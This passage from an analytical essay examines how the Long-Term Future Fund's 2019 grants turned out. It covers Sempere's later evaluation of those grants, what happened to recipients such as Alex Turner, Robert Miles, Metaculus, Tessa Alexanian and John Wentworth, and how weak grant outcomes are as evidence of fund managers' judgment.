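| Unsuccessful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| All rated grants | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

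Adding the five he left out gives 28 grants, the number the managers recommended in the two rounds, so Sempere seems to have included the two that CEA never paid. That is reasonable for testing the managers' judgment, but less so for testing what donors' money achieved.

Sempere described the result as a success rate of 30% to 40%, which part of him found disappointing. In his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and the share would be 74% if the six grants with unknown outcomes had too. His range fits best if success means beating expectations and those six are left out, which gives six of 17, or 35%.

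The unknown grants received more money than any other category. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found recipients who had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. Counting these grants as failures would have penalised recipients for not publicising their work.

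He also found that people with prior experience in what they proposed to do had done significantly better. This supports Habryka's preference for applicants with a visible record, though Sempere thought that expecting people to work for free first had drawbacks. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because experienced people are also more likely to leave traces of their work that a quick search can find.

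### What Sempere withheld

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but published only two as examples. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and a few told him it was at least somewhat useful. He feared that recipients would find public ratings stressful or unfair, and that a mistake could harm someone disproportionately. Most recipients who had failed had probably taken a sensible risk, and he did not want others to treat them badly for it. He asked forum users what they thought of the trade-off.

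These are good reasons, but readers had less to examine than Habryka had given them in 2019. Only a small group could see which three grants Sempere considered unsuccessful, so nobody else could correct him as Colbourn had corrected Habryka about the EA Hotel.

Kocherga was one of the published examples. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the $50,000 had kept the centre going until 2020, when it became financially independent. It had since moved online and was holding eight to twelve events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere judged the grant to have been as successful as expected.

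Habryka hoped the grant would keep the centre going and also strengthen the connection between Russians and people working on the long-term future elsewhere, so that talent and ideas could move between them. Sempere's published assessment contains no evidence on whether this happened. Attendance had also barely changed from the figure of about 100 a week that Habryka gave in April 2019. A reader who compares the two documents could fairly give the grant a lower rating.

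In the original write-up, Habryka called the centre financially self-sustaining, although its application said that the team needed help with expenses until it became profitable. Matyuhin's later account suggests that the application was right.

### How readers interpreted the results

Readers disagreed about whether the results were good. One thought, without being sure, that so many positive ratings meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another set aside the grants with unknown results and saw a fairly even split between results that were better than expected, as expected and worse than expected. This reader took the split as a sign that the managers had expected about the right amount of success.

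That conclusion depends on whose expectations Sempere used, and a reader asked him about this. He replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose given in the write-up, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He had seen the published reasons but not the applications. The write-ups were therefore his standard for the whole evaluation, but some gave him little to judge by, and he found the reasoning behind certain grants opaque.

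When a write-up was vague about a grant's purpose, Sempere had to judge in hindsight what the managers had expected. Researchers who produced little seemed to him to have had less definite plans, but he admitted that he might be seeing their plans that way because they had failed. He was more confident that grants for conferences and workshops had generally delivered what they promised.

Another complaint was that his categories did not measure how much good a grant had done. As one commenter pointed out, the table is consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the total benefit. The number of successful grants is a poor measure for a fund that expects most of its value to come from a few great successes.

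A high success rate can be a bad sign if managers achieve it by rejecting anything strange. In an invented example, 99 out of 100 applications are worth between 0 and 2 units of benefit, with an average of 1, and one odd-looking application is worth 1,000. A manager who avoids the odd one but picks the best of the others might get nearly 2 units per grant and almost never fail, while choosing at random would yield about 11 units per grant on average. The commenter who raised this possibility did not believe that the fund did worse than a lottery, but the example shows why readers cannot tell from Sempere's table whether the fund took too much risk or too little.

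The head of EA Funds welcomed the evaluation and raised the idea of paying $2,000 for any review that forum users rated highly enough, whatever it concluded. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar. The published reasons made an outside evaluation possible, but no one had to carry one out, and the managers did not have to respond to it.

### Four April grants and what became of them

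Habryka supported the April grant to Alex Turner because of Turner's working methods, though he doubted Turner's research on impact measures. Turner later worked on other problems, including ways to steer a trained AI model by altering its internal activity, and in 2025 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The fund supported him several more times. In the fund's April 2023 report, Habryka wrote that he still disagreed strongly with Turner's research directions, but that the grants to him were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years.

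This is roughly what Habryka had hoped for, and readers can tell because he had assessed Turner separately from the project. If he had only praised the research, Turner's change of direction might have looked like a failure. But he hadn't said what result would show that the grant had failed. He also had a part in the renewals and wrote the later praise himself, so neither is independent evidence. A job at a large laboratory shows only that an employer valued Turner's skills.

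Habryka wrote that videos on Robert Miles's channel averaged about 20,000 views, which gave outsiders a figure for judging Miles's $39,000 grant later. By June 2021, according to Sempere, the nine videos made since the grant had averaged 107,000 views, for a total of about 963,000. Counting only that grant, each view cost about 4 cents. Sempere assumed that Miles received a similar grant every year and arrived at 7 cents, though his figures give about 8. He thought even 30 cents would be cheap, and rated the grant more successful than expected.

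Miles's audience grew far more than anyone had predicted, but Habryka had praised him for not chasing views at the expense of good explanations. The purpose was to interest future researchers in AI safety. The write-up gave readers no way to measure that result, which Habryka cared about most, and Sempere conceded that nobody knew how many researchers the videos had produced. Miles had also written in his application that he wanted to become a technical researcher, but in 2025 he was still making videos and was known mainly for them.

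Habryka worried that Metaculus would struggle without a full-time leader, which was close to a prediction. He hoped that the $70,000 would help it hire one. He quoted the application as saying that the site had about 10,000 registered users, more than 120,000 predictions and over 1,000 questions. Metaculus later got full-time leadership. Deger Turan was its chief executive in 2025, and the site was still running in 2026.

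The outcome fits Habryka's hope but does not test his prediction, which was about what would happen if nobody took the job. It also does not show that the grant caused the outcome, because the fund let Metaculus decide how to spend the money. Readers could learn more from the application, in which Metaculus promised specific features, such as private groups and a way to link related questions so that a change in one forecast would affect others. Anyone could look at the site a year later and see which of these existed.

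Tessa Alexanian received $26,250 for a biosecurity summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wage explained in two sentences that the grant would pay for a one-day event immediately after SynBioBeta, an industry conference, and that the managers had introduced Alexanian to experienced people who could help. The event took place as Catalyst, and a May 2021 retrospective on the EA Forum put attendance at 100. If the grant covered the whole event, it cost about $260 per person. By 2025 Alexanian was technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which works on safeguards for biotechnology.

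Readers could easily check whether Alexanian had held the summit. But Wage had not said how many people should attend or what attendees should do afterwards, so an attendance of 100 might have pleased or disappointed the managers. Alexanian's later career is encouraging, but she was already organising biosecurity events before the fund supported her, so she might well have taken the same path without the grant.

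### A success with a short explanation

John Wentworth received $30,000 in November 2019, the same amount as Turner in April, to develop a theory of abstraction. He wanted to understand how an agent can use simplified concepts to reason about the world it is part of. Habryka explained the grant in 73 words. He wrote that researchers at MIRI had been excited by Wentworth's ideas, that others had sent strong testimonials, and that several leading researchers had responded well to his posts on the AI Alignment Forum. He mentioned no doubts and did not say what the research might achieve.

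Wentworth kept working on abstraction, and by 2025 he was one of the better-known independent researchers in the field. A fund can evidently make a promising grant without explaining it at length. This is unsurprising, because Habryka wrote the explanation after the committee had decided, and the same people chose the grants in both rounds.

The case provides little evidence on whether long write-ups lead to better decisions. Wentworth is an obvious example because he became well known, but a fair comparison would follow all fifteen November recipients, including the little-known ones. He had also posted so much that outsiders could judge his work for themselves, which they could not do for a recipient whom Habryka recommended on the basis of private references. Readers can see that Wentworth did well, but with only 73 words to go on, they cannot tell whether he did so in the way Habryka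 expected.

### How much the results can show

Even a complete list of outcomes would be weak evidence of how good a fund is if the fund looks for rare successes. Suppose a good fund makes 20 grants, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming a great success. The chance that none succeeds is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a worse fund whose 20 grants each have a 2.5% chance, it is 0.975^20, or about 60%.

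Finding no great successes therefore favours the possibility that this is the worse fund, but only by about 60 to 36, or 1.7 to 1. An outsider who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would now put the chance that this is the worse fund at about 63%. Finding a single great success would be weaker evidence, favouring the good fund by about 1.2 to 1.

These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates. On the same assumptions, a fund would have to make 116 grants without a great success before the odds reached 20 to 1 against it. The Long-Term Future Fund made 49 grants in 2019, and if none had been a great success, the odds against it would still have been less than 4 to 1. An outsider would also have to wait years for the outcomes and agree with others about what counts as great.

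Recorded reasons help because they contain many smaller claims that are easier to check. To recommend a grant, a manager may rely on beliefs about whether an organiser will deliver an event, whether a researcher will publish and whether a team has the partners it claims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good manager is right about 80% of such claims and a poor one about 60%. If 16 out of 20 claims are true, that result is about 6 times as likely from the good manager as from the poor one. If only 12 are true, it is about 8 times as likely from the poor one. Outsiders can therefore learn more about a manager's judgment from 20 ordinary claims than from 20 grants that each had a small chance of success.

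Outsiders can check some of these claims even when the outcome is unknown. There is no public confirmation that olympiad contestants received copies of HPMOR, but Samin could still dispute Habryka's statement that Yagudin was coordinating with the Russian printing team. Published reasons also help outsiders recognise luck. If a manager funds a researcher to pursue one idea and the researcher succeeds with a different one, the manager deserves less credit than the result suggests, unless the manager had said, as Habryka did of Turner, that the idea was not the reason for the grant.

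This evidence also has limits. A manager may be good at predicting whether people will finish their projects but bad at spotting the one that will matter enormously. Managers who know that readers will check their claims may also make only safe ones. Habryka's April write-ups contain many more claims than Wage's, but few of those claims include a date or a number, so an outsider who wants to score them must first decide what would have counted as correct.
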